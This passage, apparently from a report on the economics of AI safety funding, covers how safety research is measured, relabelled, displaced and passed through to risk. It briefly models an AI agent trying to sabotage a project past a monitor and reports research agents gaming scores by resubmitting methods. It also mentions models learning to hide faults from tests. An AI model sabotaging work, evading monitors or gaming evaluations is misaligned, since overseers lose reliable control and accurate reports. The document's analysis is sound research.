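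Publications are easier for outsiders to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers as safety or non-safety from their titles alone. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Anthropic's decline surprised the analyst, who suggests that safety may have kept its share of the company's research while product teams published more.

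The method also hides most of the ambiguity in dual-use work. The language model gave each title a probability of being about safety, and the analyst then counted it as either safety or not, so ten papers at 40 percent count as no safety papers and ten at 60 percent count as ten. The analyst also notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's blog posts are hard to compare with DeepMind's index of papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in 2024 that about 2 percent of research across the whole AI field was about safety.

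### Safety tests that track capability

One can judge research by the tests it tries to improve instead of by how researchers describe it. If bigger and more capable models do better on a safety test anyway, a high score is weak evidence of safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether this happens on many common benchmarks (standard tests of AI models).

They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test so that its results had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models:

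capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This single score accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scores 4.58, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 1.10, and a small Qwen model scores −7.56.

The final step was to compare the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties,

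correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 percent. The next table shows some of the real results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave less safely.

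| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% |
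| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Tests of general capability have an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so the first five benchmarks look much like ordinary capability tests. The researchers treat anything below 40 percent as low. ETHICS, whose lead author also worked on this study, is among the benchmarks most strongly correlated with capability.

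A plausible explanation is that some tests measure what a model knows and others measure what it tends to do. A model may know that blackmail is wrong and still choose it in a game. But Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such distinctions without measurements, and the bias test BBQ shows how small the difference can be. BBQ asks questions that invite stereotyped answers. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, so a fair model should say that it doesn't know. Scores on this version have a −37.3 percent correlation with general capabilities. In the other version, the text contains the answer, and the correlation is 76.8 percent because the test mostly measures reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results from this second version as a safety measure.

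How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its questions. A model that is right half the time and always assigns 50 percent confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90 percent of the time and always assigns 90 percent. But their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between confidence and outcome, are 0.25 and 0.09, respectively (lower is better). Across the language models in the study, better Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

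*Safetywashing* is most persuasive as a warning about headline scores, and less so when it treats whole research areas as capability research because of the benchmarks they use. GPQA, for example, is also used to test scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. A good oversight experiment tests whether a non-expert can get the truth from a model that knows the answers. *Safetywashing* accepts a similar point about the Brier score, which it says can be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

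An improvement can still have value when the correlation is high, because more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes in areas such as medicine. The researchers say that a badly designed test may correlate with nothing, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation can change as developers change their training methods.

Later work has followed the paper's advice to separate honesty from accuracy. The MASK benchmark (2025), also led by Ren, uses neutral questions to establish a model's beliefs, then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure. A false answer that matches the model's beliefs doesn't count as dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest, so a developer could not claim an improvement in honesty just by building a larger model.

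### Correlation and spillover

These correlations compare finished models, so they don't estimate the capability spillover rate, χ, which is the effect of additional safety research on capabilities. A correlation of 80 percent on a test therefore doesn't show that related research has large spillovers.

Training compute is the most obvious reason why a benchmark's correlation with capability can differ from the spillover from safety research. Training a model with more compute usually improves both its conversation and its mathematics. MT-Bench has a correlation of 79.8 percent with training compute, slightly more than with capability. Its correlation with capability might still be high if nobody had ever done safety research.

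Suppose a new method adds ten points to every model's TruthfulQA score and changes nothing else. The method has a χ of zero, but the correlation stays at 81.2 percent because the models keep their ranks. Conversely, comparing safety scores between existing chat models would miss the spillover from the work on induction heads, which helped people design the H3 and Hyena models.

The choice of models also affects the result. In a sample that ranges from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, almost any measure that improves with size will correlate strongly with capabilities. Among ten models of similar size, differences in safety training might matter much more. Companies with the most compute may also spend the most on safety training, which would raise the correlation even if that training had no effect on capabilities.

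An experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could train two copies of a model, apply a safety method to one, and compare their general capabilities. To estimate χ, they would compare any capability gain per dollar of safety research with the gain per dollar of ordinary capability research. The experiment would still miss knowledge that spreads to later projects and other companies.

### How a reward for safety encourages relabelling

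Under a quota or subsidy, laboratories have money at stake in how dual-use research is counted. Suppose a government requires a safety share of 10 percent, and the laboratory from the earlier example has a share of 6 percent under the counterfactual rule. The laboratory could move 4 percent of its budget into new safety research, or it could describe that much more of its dual-use work as safety research without reassigning any researchers or chips.

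A company that cares only about profit will relabel a project if

cost of relabelling + chance of detection × penalty < profit lost by doing real safety research instead

If relabelling its research as safety work costs a company $1 million, the penalty is $50 million, and real safety research would reduce its profits by $10 million, the company relabels unless the chance of detection is at least 18 percent. With dual-use work, it may not have to lie, because honest people can disagree about the main purpose of an experiment that makes a model follow instructions better.

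Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured relabelling in response to a tax incentive. China cut the tax rate on profits from 25 to 15 percent for high-tech firms that spent enough of their revenue on research. From 2008, the minimum was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones. A medium-sized firm with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million could save about 1 million yuan in tax by reporting another half a million yuan of research.

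Unusually many firms reported research spending just above the minimum, and unusually few just below it. Some had evidently relabelled ordinary office costs as research. The cluster above the minimum could by itself have come from firms doing more research, but Chinese companies record research as part of their administrative expenses, and other administrative expenses fell abruptly at the same minimum. Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research.

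Most of the reported research was therefore real, and doubling real research would raise a firm's productivity by an estimated 9 percent. In the study's simulations, a fixed minimum also worked better than a tax credit when relabelling was common. One likely reason is that a credit rewards every relabelled yuan, while a minimum rewards relabelling only up to the required amount. So a safety quota can still be useful when firms relabel some research, but relabelling reduces what it achieves.

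Relabelling also inflates estimates of additionality. If laboratories report $700,000 of extra safety research for every $1 million in grants, but a quarter of that increase is relabelled capability research, the true value of a is about 0.53. Subsidizing relabelled work may also increase hazard. If the government pays 20 percent of a laboratory's reported safety spending, the laboratory could relabel $100 million of capability research and spend the $20 million subsidy on more capability research.

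Relabelling is probably easier in AI than it was for Chinese manufacturers. A tax inspector can tell an office rent bill from a laboratory's payroll, but the records of a safety experiment and a capability experiment may look identical.

### What an auditor would need to see

Auditors could start with total compute, which Gan points out is detectable and quantifiable. Gan adds that cloud providers can distinguish between training a model and running it for customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent auditors, but according to Gan it sets no amount of compute for safety research, so they have no share to check.

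A company's own labels would be more useful if researchers had to choose them before running an experiment and could not change them later without leaving a record. Auditors would also need to read project proposals, talk to the researchers, see where the results went and check what the team worked on before. A project labeled as safety is at least dual-use if it repeatedly supplies training data for the next commercial model. If a team's safety research rose suddenly just after a quota began, and the same people's work on "model quality" fell by the same amount, that would suggest relabeling, as the fall in administrative expenses did in China.

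Nobody could examine every experiment this way, but a random sample might be enough. Suppose a company labels 6 percent of its compute as safety, and auditors check 100 jobs from that portion, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen. If they reject 30, the best estimate of the true share is 4.2 percent, give or take about half a percentage point. They should also sample the compute labeled as capability research, since a cautious company may have put some safety research there.

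Outsiders may soon have enough access to try this. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams and have them monitor its published figures. Evaluators who can see only the labels would add little, because a company's labels can be consistent even when the definition behind them is poor.

Gan's model suggests that auditors should look especially closely at spillovers. The regulator in the model must divide compute before knowing how safety research works. Under Gan's main assumptions, this ignorance can raise the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. Learning whether safety research also advances capabilities would remove that added risk, but learning whether it is unproductive would not reduce the risk at all. This is because spillovers partly make up for the compute that safety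 research uses, so a regulator who knew about them could require more safety research without making customers worse off. But Gan considers only spillover rates of 0 and 0.2, and assumes that the regulator could learn the right one for free.

No audit of current projects can fully apply the counterfactual rule. Regulators could get closer by collecting detailed figures for a year or two before announcing a quota. They could then compare changes at companies above and below the minimum, as Chen and colleagues did with Chinese firms. Their estimate would be much less precise, because there are only a handful of large AI developers.

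## How much safety knowledge extra funding buys

Even a perfect audit of safety research would measure only money, compute or working hours. Hazard falls because of what researchers learn, and doubling the funding rarely doubles what they learn. Some of the extra money goes into higher pay, some of the new staff repeat each other's work, and a discovery may be useless until somebody solves a related problem. Much of the disagreement about the safety elasticity, ε, concerns the size of these losses.

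### Pay and the supply of researchers

If skilled researchers are scarce, a subsidy raises their pay before it raises their number. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this effect in US government research spending. Most research money pays salaries, and the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so a significant part of any increase in funding goes into higher wages. The effect was strongest in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. By that estimate, a programme expected to add 100 researchers may add only 67 to 77.

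Suppose that a field spends all its money on salaries, and that 1 percent higher pay attracts s percent more researchers. When spending rises by 10 percent,

rise in the number of researchers ≈ 10% × s / (1 + s)

With s at 0.5, the field gets 3.3 percent more researchers and pays everyone 6.7 percent more. With s at 2, it gets 6.7 percent more researchers and pays everyone 3.3 percent more. Employers who receive no grant have to match the higher pay, so they can afford fewer researchers. Goolsbee points out that government funding directly crowds out private research in this way.

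If the funder measures grants in dollars and research in working hours, this loss belongs in the additionality term, a, of the one-line formula. An estimate of ε based on dollars of research already includes the loss, so lowering a as well would count it twice.

Raising pay attracts researchers to a single organisation much more easily than to a whole field. Lehr estimates that a firm would lose about 26 percent of its inventors if it cut their pay by 10 percent. A safety organisation that raised pay by 10 percent might therefore grow by about a quarter, but many of its recruits would come from other safety organisations. If all safety organisations raised pay together, they could gain only people from outside the field.

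Technical AI safety had roughly 600 full-time staff in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022, so the field can grow. It is much harder to find experienced people to lead new projects within a few months. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that subsidising the demand for scientists achieves little unless the education system trains more of them. This is a reason for safety funders to pay for training as well as jobs, but a doctoral student who starts now may finish too late to help with the systems that worry the funders most. Higher pay may still help by attracting next year's students and stopping experienced people from leaving for capability work.

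### The cost of changing direction

A funder can also try to persuade established scientists to change what they study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for research on chosen topics. Most applicants already worked on something similar. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the results, reports that the similarity of a scientist's work to the topic matters far more than the amount of money offered. The effect of being in the top 1 percent for similarity is about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

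Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) includes an abstract of an early draft on the cost of changing what scientists study. Moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The change may not last. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) reports that the effects on what scientists studied and how much they produced faded after four to five years. The competitions offered $2 million to $3 million each, and a lasting change might take far more.

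Still, Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Researchers can probably change direction more easily in AI than in biology. Somebody who trains language models to write better code can use the same chips and much of the same software to train them to be more honest. Moving that person to mathematical theory would be harder. So a funder who wants many applicants quickly will mostly attract people whose work barely has to change, which makes it more likely that they will just relabel their existing work as safety research.

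### Where the extra researchers come from

When a safety organisation hires from a capability team, the grant may also slow capability research. Let m be the units of capability research lost for each unit of safety research gained. The formula becomes

proportional fall in hazard ≈ a × g × (p × ε − (χ − m) × η / k)

If a quarter of the new researchers come from capability teams that leave the posts empty, and all are equally productive, m is 0.25. That is slightly more than the illustrative spillover rate of 0.2, so the net effect of the grant is to slow capability progress. With the other illustrative values, the grant's effect on capabilities then lowers hazard by about 0.02 percent instead of raising it by 0.07 percent. Both figures are tiny compared with the direct reduction of 2.8 percent. A rich developer will usually fill the posts anyway, and then m reflects only the delay and any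 difference in skill between the old and new employees.

Economists have studied this kind of displacement in energy research. It matters a great deal for climate policy, because the estimated benefits of energy research are much smaller in a model with a fixed number of researchers than in one where new energy research displaces no other research. *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (Popp and Newell, 2009) looks for displacement first between industries and then within firms.

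Popp and Newell related each industry's company-funded research to total energy research in the US economy. The food industry does almost no energy research, so if its research fell when energy research rose elsewhere, that would suggest energy research was displacing other research. They found no such fall in industries like this.

Industries that do energy research are harder to judge. Oil refiners, for example, do only about 27 percent of it. If companies add $100 million of energy research, refiners' total research should rise by just $27 million if they cut no other work. In most cases the data could not distinguish a rise of that size from no rise at all. A flat total would mean that refiners had cut $100 million of other work only if they had done all the new energy research.

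Popp and Newell therefore examined the patents of individual firms between 1970 and 1999. Among 31 firms with patents in alternative energy, each additional energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of another kind. This suggests complete displacement, but the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and the variables meant to separate cause from effect were weak. They found no displacement among 13 firms in the car industry, but could easily have missed it in so small a sample.

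A funder also needs to know what kind of research was lost. Popp and Newell sorted the patents of 12 oil companies by subject. The share of patents in alternative energy had a correlation of −0.70 with the share in refining and −0.39 with the share in pollution control. Some negative correlations are inevitable because the shares have to add up to 100 percent. Still, the companies seem to have given up mainly research that would have increased the supply of fossil fuels, and losing that research may be a benefit of the policy.

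In the published version, Popp and Newell (2012) concluded that firms had moved towards more profitable research and had not simply run short of money. Why a developer cuts research affects what a grant can do. An outside grant for monitoring might save interpretability research that the developer would otherwise cut to pay for better monitoring, but it would make no difference if the developer were cutting that research because customers no longer cared about it.

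Researchers could run a similar test for AI by checking whether a developer's capability teams shrink or publish less when its safety teams grow. But a company with rising revenue expands both at once, so the test would need safety teams to grow for a reason unrelated to revenue, such as a new legal requirement. Popp and Newell cite a survey of Austrian firms, most of which had cancelled or postponed other projects to do the environmental research that new pollution standards required.

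### Returns to more research

Suppose now that all the new researchers are additional and as skilled as the old ones. They may still produce less than a proportional increase in knowledge. The standard way to describe this comes from Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

new knowledge per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is existing knowledge and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much in a year. If λ is 0.75, they discover only 68 percent more, because some of them try the same ideas. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old results make new ones easier to find, and negative if the easy discoveries are already gone, an effect economists call "fishing out".

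For a field that starts with almost no knowledge and keeps the same number of researchers for T years, the equation gives

final knowledge ∝ (L^λ × T)^(1 / (1 − φ))

With λ at 0.75 and φ at −0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces 41 percent more knowledge. Doubling the number of years instead takes the same total working hours but produces 59 percent more, because researchers duplicate less of each other's work when they work one after another. However, a funder who expects dangerous systems within three years can't spread the work over six.

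*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates how quickly discoveries become harder to make. Chip makers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* finds a similar pattern in academic science, where the numbers of scientists and papers have risen much faster than the number of discoveries that replace older ones.

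The implied returns to research differ by field. If we ignore duplication, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a φ of about −2.1 for the economy as a whole and 0.8 for chips. With these values, 1 percent more research raises productivity by about 0.3 percent in the long run, and the number of transistors on a chip by 5 percent. Part of the difference comes from the units, since a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful. Safety research has the same measurement problem, because a large gain on a test may correspond to a small fall in hazard.

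φ could even be positive in safety research for now. The field is young, and each generation of models gives it new things to study. But some of its findings also go out of date when developers change how they build models.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that returns are often roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of research adds the same amount. His argument assumes we don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose a solution will cost somewhere between $10 million and $10 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely. Raising total spending from $100 million to $200 million then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion also adds 10 points, but takes ten times as much extra money. A field with many such problems will solve about the same number with each doubling of its budget.

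The following table compares three kinds of returns, assuming that hazard is inversely proportional to safety knowledge. The logarithmic row also assumes that existing research is 100 times the smallest amount that would produce any results.

| Returns | Knowledge gained from 10% more research | Knowledge gained from 100% more | Fall in hazard from 100% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% | 100% | 50% |
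| Square-root | 4.9% | 41% | 29% |
| Logarithmic | 2.1% | 15% | 13% |

The illustrative ε of 0.5 matches the square-root row. With logarithmic returns, ε would be about 0.22, and the grant in the opening example would lower hazard by 1.1 percent instead of 2.7 percent. Under logarithmic returns, though, ε is higher in a smaller field, and it would reach 0.5 if existing research were only about seven times the minimum.

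The percentages in the table refer to all research so far, not to one year's budget. If a field has done the equivalent of five years of research at its present rate, raising its budget by 10 percent for one year adds only 2 percent to the total.

### Safeguards that depend on each other

Developers need several safeguards, and the value of improving one may depend on the others. The analysis so far leaves this out because it treats safety knowledge as a single quantity.

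Suppose criminals want to use a model to design a weapon. They could steal the model in ten weeks, trick it with clever prompts in four or bribe an employee in eight. They will choose the fastest route, so the model is safe for four weeks. A funder who doubles spending on protection against theft might make stealing the model take 20 weeks, but the criminals would still need only four. Doubling the time it takes to trick the model would protect it for eight weeks. Further work on blocking prompts would then achieve nothing unless somebody also made bribery slower.

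Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this "weakest-link" case in 1983 with an island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall, and the lowest part determines whether the island floods. By contrast, when each safeguard prevents a different kind of accident, their effects roughly add up, so improving any of them helps.

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) describes a less extreme kind of dependence. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of work on each task, because a product is valuable only if workers perform every task well. If three safeguards must all work, and they have 90, 90 and 50 percent chances of working, the chance of success is 40.5 percent. Improving the third by 5 percentage points adds about 4 points to the chance of success, whereas improving the first by the same amount adds only 2.3. Improvements to one safeguard are worth more when the others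 are good, so a field that improves all of them together may not face such steep diminishing returns.

Returns can also rise sharply once research passes a threshold. Suppose an AI agent tries 100 times to sabotage a project, and the project fails if a monitor misses even one attempt. If the monitor catches 90 percent of attempts, the project is almost certain to fail. If it catches 99 percent, the project has a 37 percent chance of surviving, and if it catches 99.9 percent, the chance is 90 percent. The first tenfold reduction in missed attempts adds 37 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the second adds 54. A third would add only 9, so returns eventually fall again. The high upfront costs that Trout attributes to safety research can also create thresholds, because half the money for an experiment that needs a large computer may buy no result.

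Thresholds are compatible with Cotton-Barratt's argument, in which every problem has one. Returns look smooth to a funder because nobody knows where the thresholds are and a large field has many of them. A funder with a single project should worry about falling just short of its threshold, but a funder who supports a whole field should worry more about neglecting a safeguard, because even generous funding has a low ε if it all goes to safeguards that are already strong.

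### Automated safety research

If AI systems can do safety research, funders may be able to buy more of it without competing for scarce researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

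For each fault, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five other agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, saw the model's scores on three to five safety tests, and tried again. The agents shared their results but weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

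A method's score on each test was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, so a method that raised a model from 60 percent to 80 scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which treats the tests much like Kremer's tasks. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 average 0.33, but their geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed while neglecting one test.

The top method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people, averaging two and a half years of experience in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' methods surpassed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average.

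This was not an even contest. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Still, the agents were cheap. They cost about $4 an hour each to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the human participants received. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. (These figures leave out the chips for training and testing.)

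Adding agents may not improve results proportionally, because the agents tend to propose similar methods. On flattery, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95 percent used the same general type of training. This looks like heavy duplication, although scores kept rising as the agents refined these methods. Sharing results seemed to help, since agents achieved 23.3 percent of the possible improvement on flattery with sharing and 17.1 percent without it, but there was only one run of each kind.

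In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72 percent. Reaching 65 percent with about 2,400 training examples is impressive, but the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the faults that Sonnet was trying to correct.

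These results depended on good tests. When the agents could see only one test for a fault, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. They would have no test to improve on for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow when a fault appears only after days of work by an AI agent, since each experiment then takes far longer than half an hour. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

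Other safety research has no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated researchers, even if they were not trying to deceive anyone, could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system, which may be worse than knowing that the problem was unsolved. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution is a coauthor of the paper.

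Compute is already replacing staff as the main input to research on faults that have good tests. A safety funder buys too little compute to affect its price, whereas hiring more experienced researchers usually drives up their pay. Money for compute is less useful when only a developer has the necessary model, as with the early version of Opus 4.8.

People remain scarce for the tasks that agents do badly, such as noticing new dangers, designing tests and checking results that have no score, and these tasks limit the overall saving. Suppose that 40 percent of a project's cost is work that agents can do, and that an hour of an agent's time replaces an hour of a person's. If the agent costs $4 an hour and the person costs $150, the project becomes 39 percent cheaper, and even free agents would save only 40 percent. If agents could do 90 percent of the work, the saving would be about 88 percent.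 Until then, cheap agents may increase demand for the few people who can do the rest, and much of the extra funding could again go into their pay.

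## How developers and other funders respond to safety funding

A developer that receives a new safety method for free may cut its own safety budget because someone else has done the work, or release a more powerful system because the method makes doing so seem safe enough. Other funders may move their money elsewhere. In the one-line formula, displaced money lowers additionality (a) and riskier releases lower pass-through (p).

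### What developers supply unaided

Developers do some safety research to please customers and avoid lawsuits, but they have less reason to do research that also helps their rivals. Suppose a method for detecting sabotage would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in accident costs. Together they would save $20 million, but a developer that funded the method alone would not recover its costs, so each waits for another to pay.

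Shared reputation causes a similar problem. Trout warns that an AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that pays to prevent such an accident also protects rivals that pay nothing.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety the market supplies when one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. For example, a travel agency might use the model for a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. The agency, rather than the provider, bears the resulting fines or reputational damage, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

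Both can reduce accidents by collecting data for safety training. For each unit the agency sells,

accident cost = b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the number of examples the agency collects and n is the number the provider collects. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data suit the agency's needs less well. β describes how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate, and b how much they cost. The agency has a target for the total in brackets, beyond which another example costs more than it saves. It collects only what the provider hasn't already supplied:

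k = target − n^ρ, or zero if the provider's data already meet the target

If the target is 1,000 and ρ is 0.5, a provider that collects 250,000 examples supplies the equivalent of 500, and the agency collects the other 500. With a subsidy, the provider might collect 490,000 examples, equivalent to 700. The agency then collects only 300, and its chatbot is no safer than before. The subsidy improves safety only when the provider has more than a million examples and the agency has stopped collecting any.

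Until then, subsidising the agencies works better because it raises their target. When β is 1, halving the cost of their data raises the target by 41 percent and reduces accidents by 29 percent. A fine that doubles the cost of accidents has the same effect on safety. Fines need no public money, but they reduce profits and may lead some firms to give up the model, whereas subsidies raise profits at the government's expense.

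Competition has mixed effects on safety investment. Firms whose products cause fewer accidents have lower costs and take sales from their rivals, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because it bargains with each firm separately and receives only part of the value of its safety work. The firms would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but they cannot arrange this through separate negotiations.

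Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes, which is its greatest weakness for a funder worried about them. It considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful. Customers can discipline a travel agency by leaving after a bad experience, but they have no comparable way to discipline a company after a catastrophe. The displacement result is still relevant to any safety work that developers do for their own reasons.

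### When one source of money replaces another

Philanthropists may respond to each other much as Tsoy's travel agencies respond to the provider. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian studied goods that benefit everyone, whoever pays for them. They showed that moving money from one contributor to another leaves total spending on the good unchanged, as long as nobody loses more than they were contributing. The same is true if a government taxes the contributors and spends the revenue on the good.

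If two foundations have $300 million each, and each gives to safety research until total safety spending equals the amount it has left for other causes, each gives $100 million, for a total of $200 million. If a government taxes each of them $30 million and spends the $60 million on safety, each foundation cuts its gift to $70 million, and the total is still $200 million.

Money from outside the group raises total spending, but by less than the amount given. If a new donor gives $60 million, each of the two foundations cuts its gift by $20 million, so total spending rises by $20 million and additionality is a third. With n such foundations, additionality is 1 / (n + 1), so with nine of them the same $60 million would add only $6 million.

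These results require strong conditions. Funders must care about the total and not about who pays, regard all safety spending as equally useful, and know what others give. They must also still be giving something. In the example, a tax of $150 million on each foundation would raise safety spending to $300 million, because neither foundation could reduce its gift below zero.

Most of these conditions do not fully hold in AI safety. Funders disagree about which research is useful, so a funder of interpretability research may not cut back when another funder pays for theory. Some funders also want credit for a project. A large grant can also attract other donors who take it as a sign of quality.

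Displacement can still be large in practice. Andreoni and Payne (2011) estimated from data on more than 8,000 American charities that government grants reduced private donations by about 75 percent of the grant amount, almost entirely because charities with grants did less fundraising. A safety organisation with a large grant might likewise stop applying to other funders, but the field loses less if those funders then support different safety groups.

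Displacing developers' own spending could matter more, since one developer's safety budget may rival a large foundation's. In 2026, some people in the field argued that grants often replace work that companies would soon do anyway. Companies do safety work as long as it is profitable, and it became more profitable after the Hugging Face incident. A grant for a monitoring tool that a company now wants may save the company money without making its systems safer.

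The argument also concerns public pressure. Visible incidents alarm people and may lead governments to act, so research that prevents small incidents could weaken support for measures against large ones. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a visible incident next year, and that it would lead to rules that lower later hazard by 20 percent. The expected reduction is 8 percent. Research that halves the chance of an incident gives up half of that, so it has to lower later hazard by about 4 percent directly to make up the loss. (This leaves out the harm that the incident itself would do.)

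The replacement argument holds for some grants but is easy to overstate. As with RLHF, even a short head start can matter. Outside researchers usually publish their results, while a company may not, so a grant that displaces one developer's research can still help the others. Quality may also differ, since a company under commercial pressure may settle for a model that passes visible tests even if it has learned to hide its faults. People who make the argument accept some of these points and recommend funding work that companies have little reason to do, such as ambitious theory, ways to verify treaties, and policy advocacy.

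The argument about public pressure is weaker. Nobody can choose the size of an incident in advance, and governments may respond with rules that do little to prevent catastrophes. An incident also comes too late as a warning if the system involved can already seize control. Funders can create some of the same pressure more safely by paying for investigations of past incidents and controlled demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

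### Pass-through with one developer

Research that nobody else would have done can still fail to lower risk if the developer responds by releasing something more dangerous. Let P be the performance of the system that a developer releases, and let B now be the quality of the available safety technology. Suppose that

risk of disaster = P² / B

Doubling performance then makes the system four times as risky, while doubling B halves the risk at any given level of performance. The developer chooses P to maximise

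benefit of P − L × P² / B

where L is its loss in a disaster. It raises performance until the benefit of one more unit equals the extra expected loss, which is 2 × L × P / B.

The effect of doubling B depends on how quickly the benefit of extra performance tapers off. In each row of the table, P starts at 10, B at 10,000 and the risk at 1 percent.

| Benefit to the developer | Performance after B doubles | Risk after B doubles | Change in risk | Pass-through |
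|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to P | 20 | 2% | +100% | −1 |
| Proportional to the logarithm of P | 14.1 | 1% | none | 0 |
| Proportional to −1/P | 12.6 | 0.79% | −21% | 1/3 |
| Any of these, with P capped at 10 | 10 | 0.5% | −50% | 1 |

Suppose safety technology doubles. If the developer's benefit is proportional to performance (P), an extra unit of performance is always worth the same, so the developer doubles performance. P² quadruples while safety technology only doubles, so risk doubles. With a logarithmic benefit, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to P. The developer raises performance by 41 percent, which doubles P² and leaves risk unchanged. With a benefit of −1/P, the value of an extra unit falls with the square of P, so the developer raises performance by only 26 percent and risk falls.

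In general, if 1 percent more performance reduces the value of an extra unit by s percent, then for small improvements

p = (s − 1) / (s + 1)

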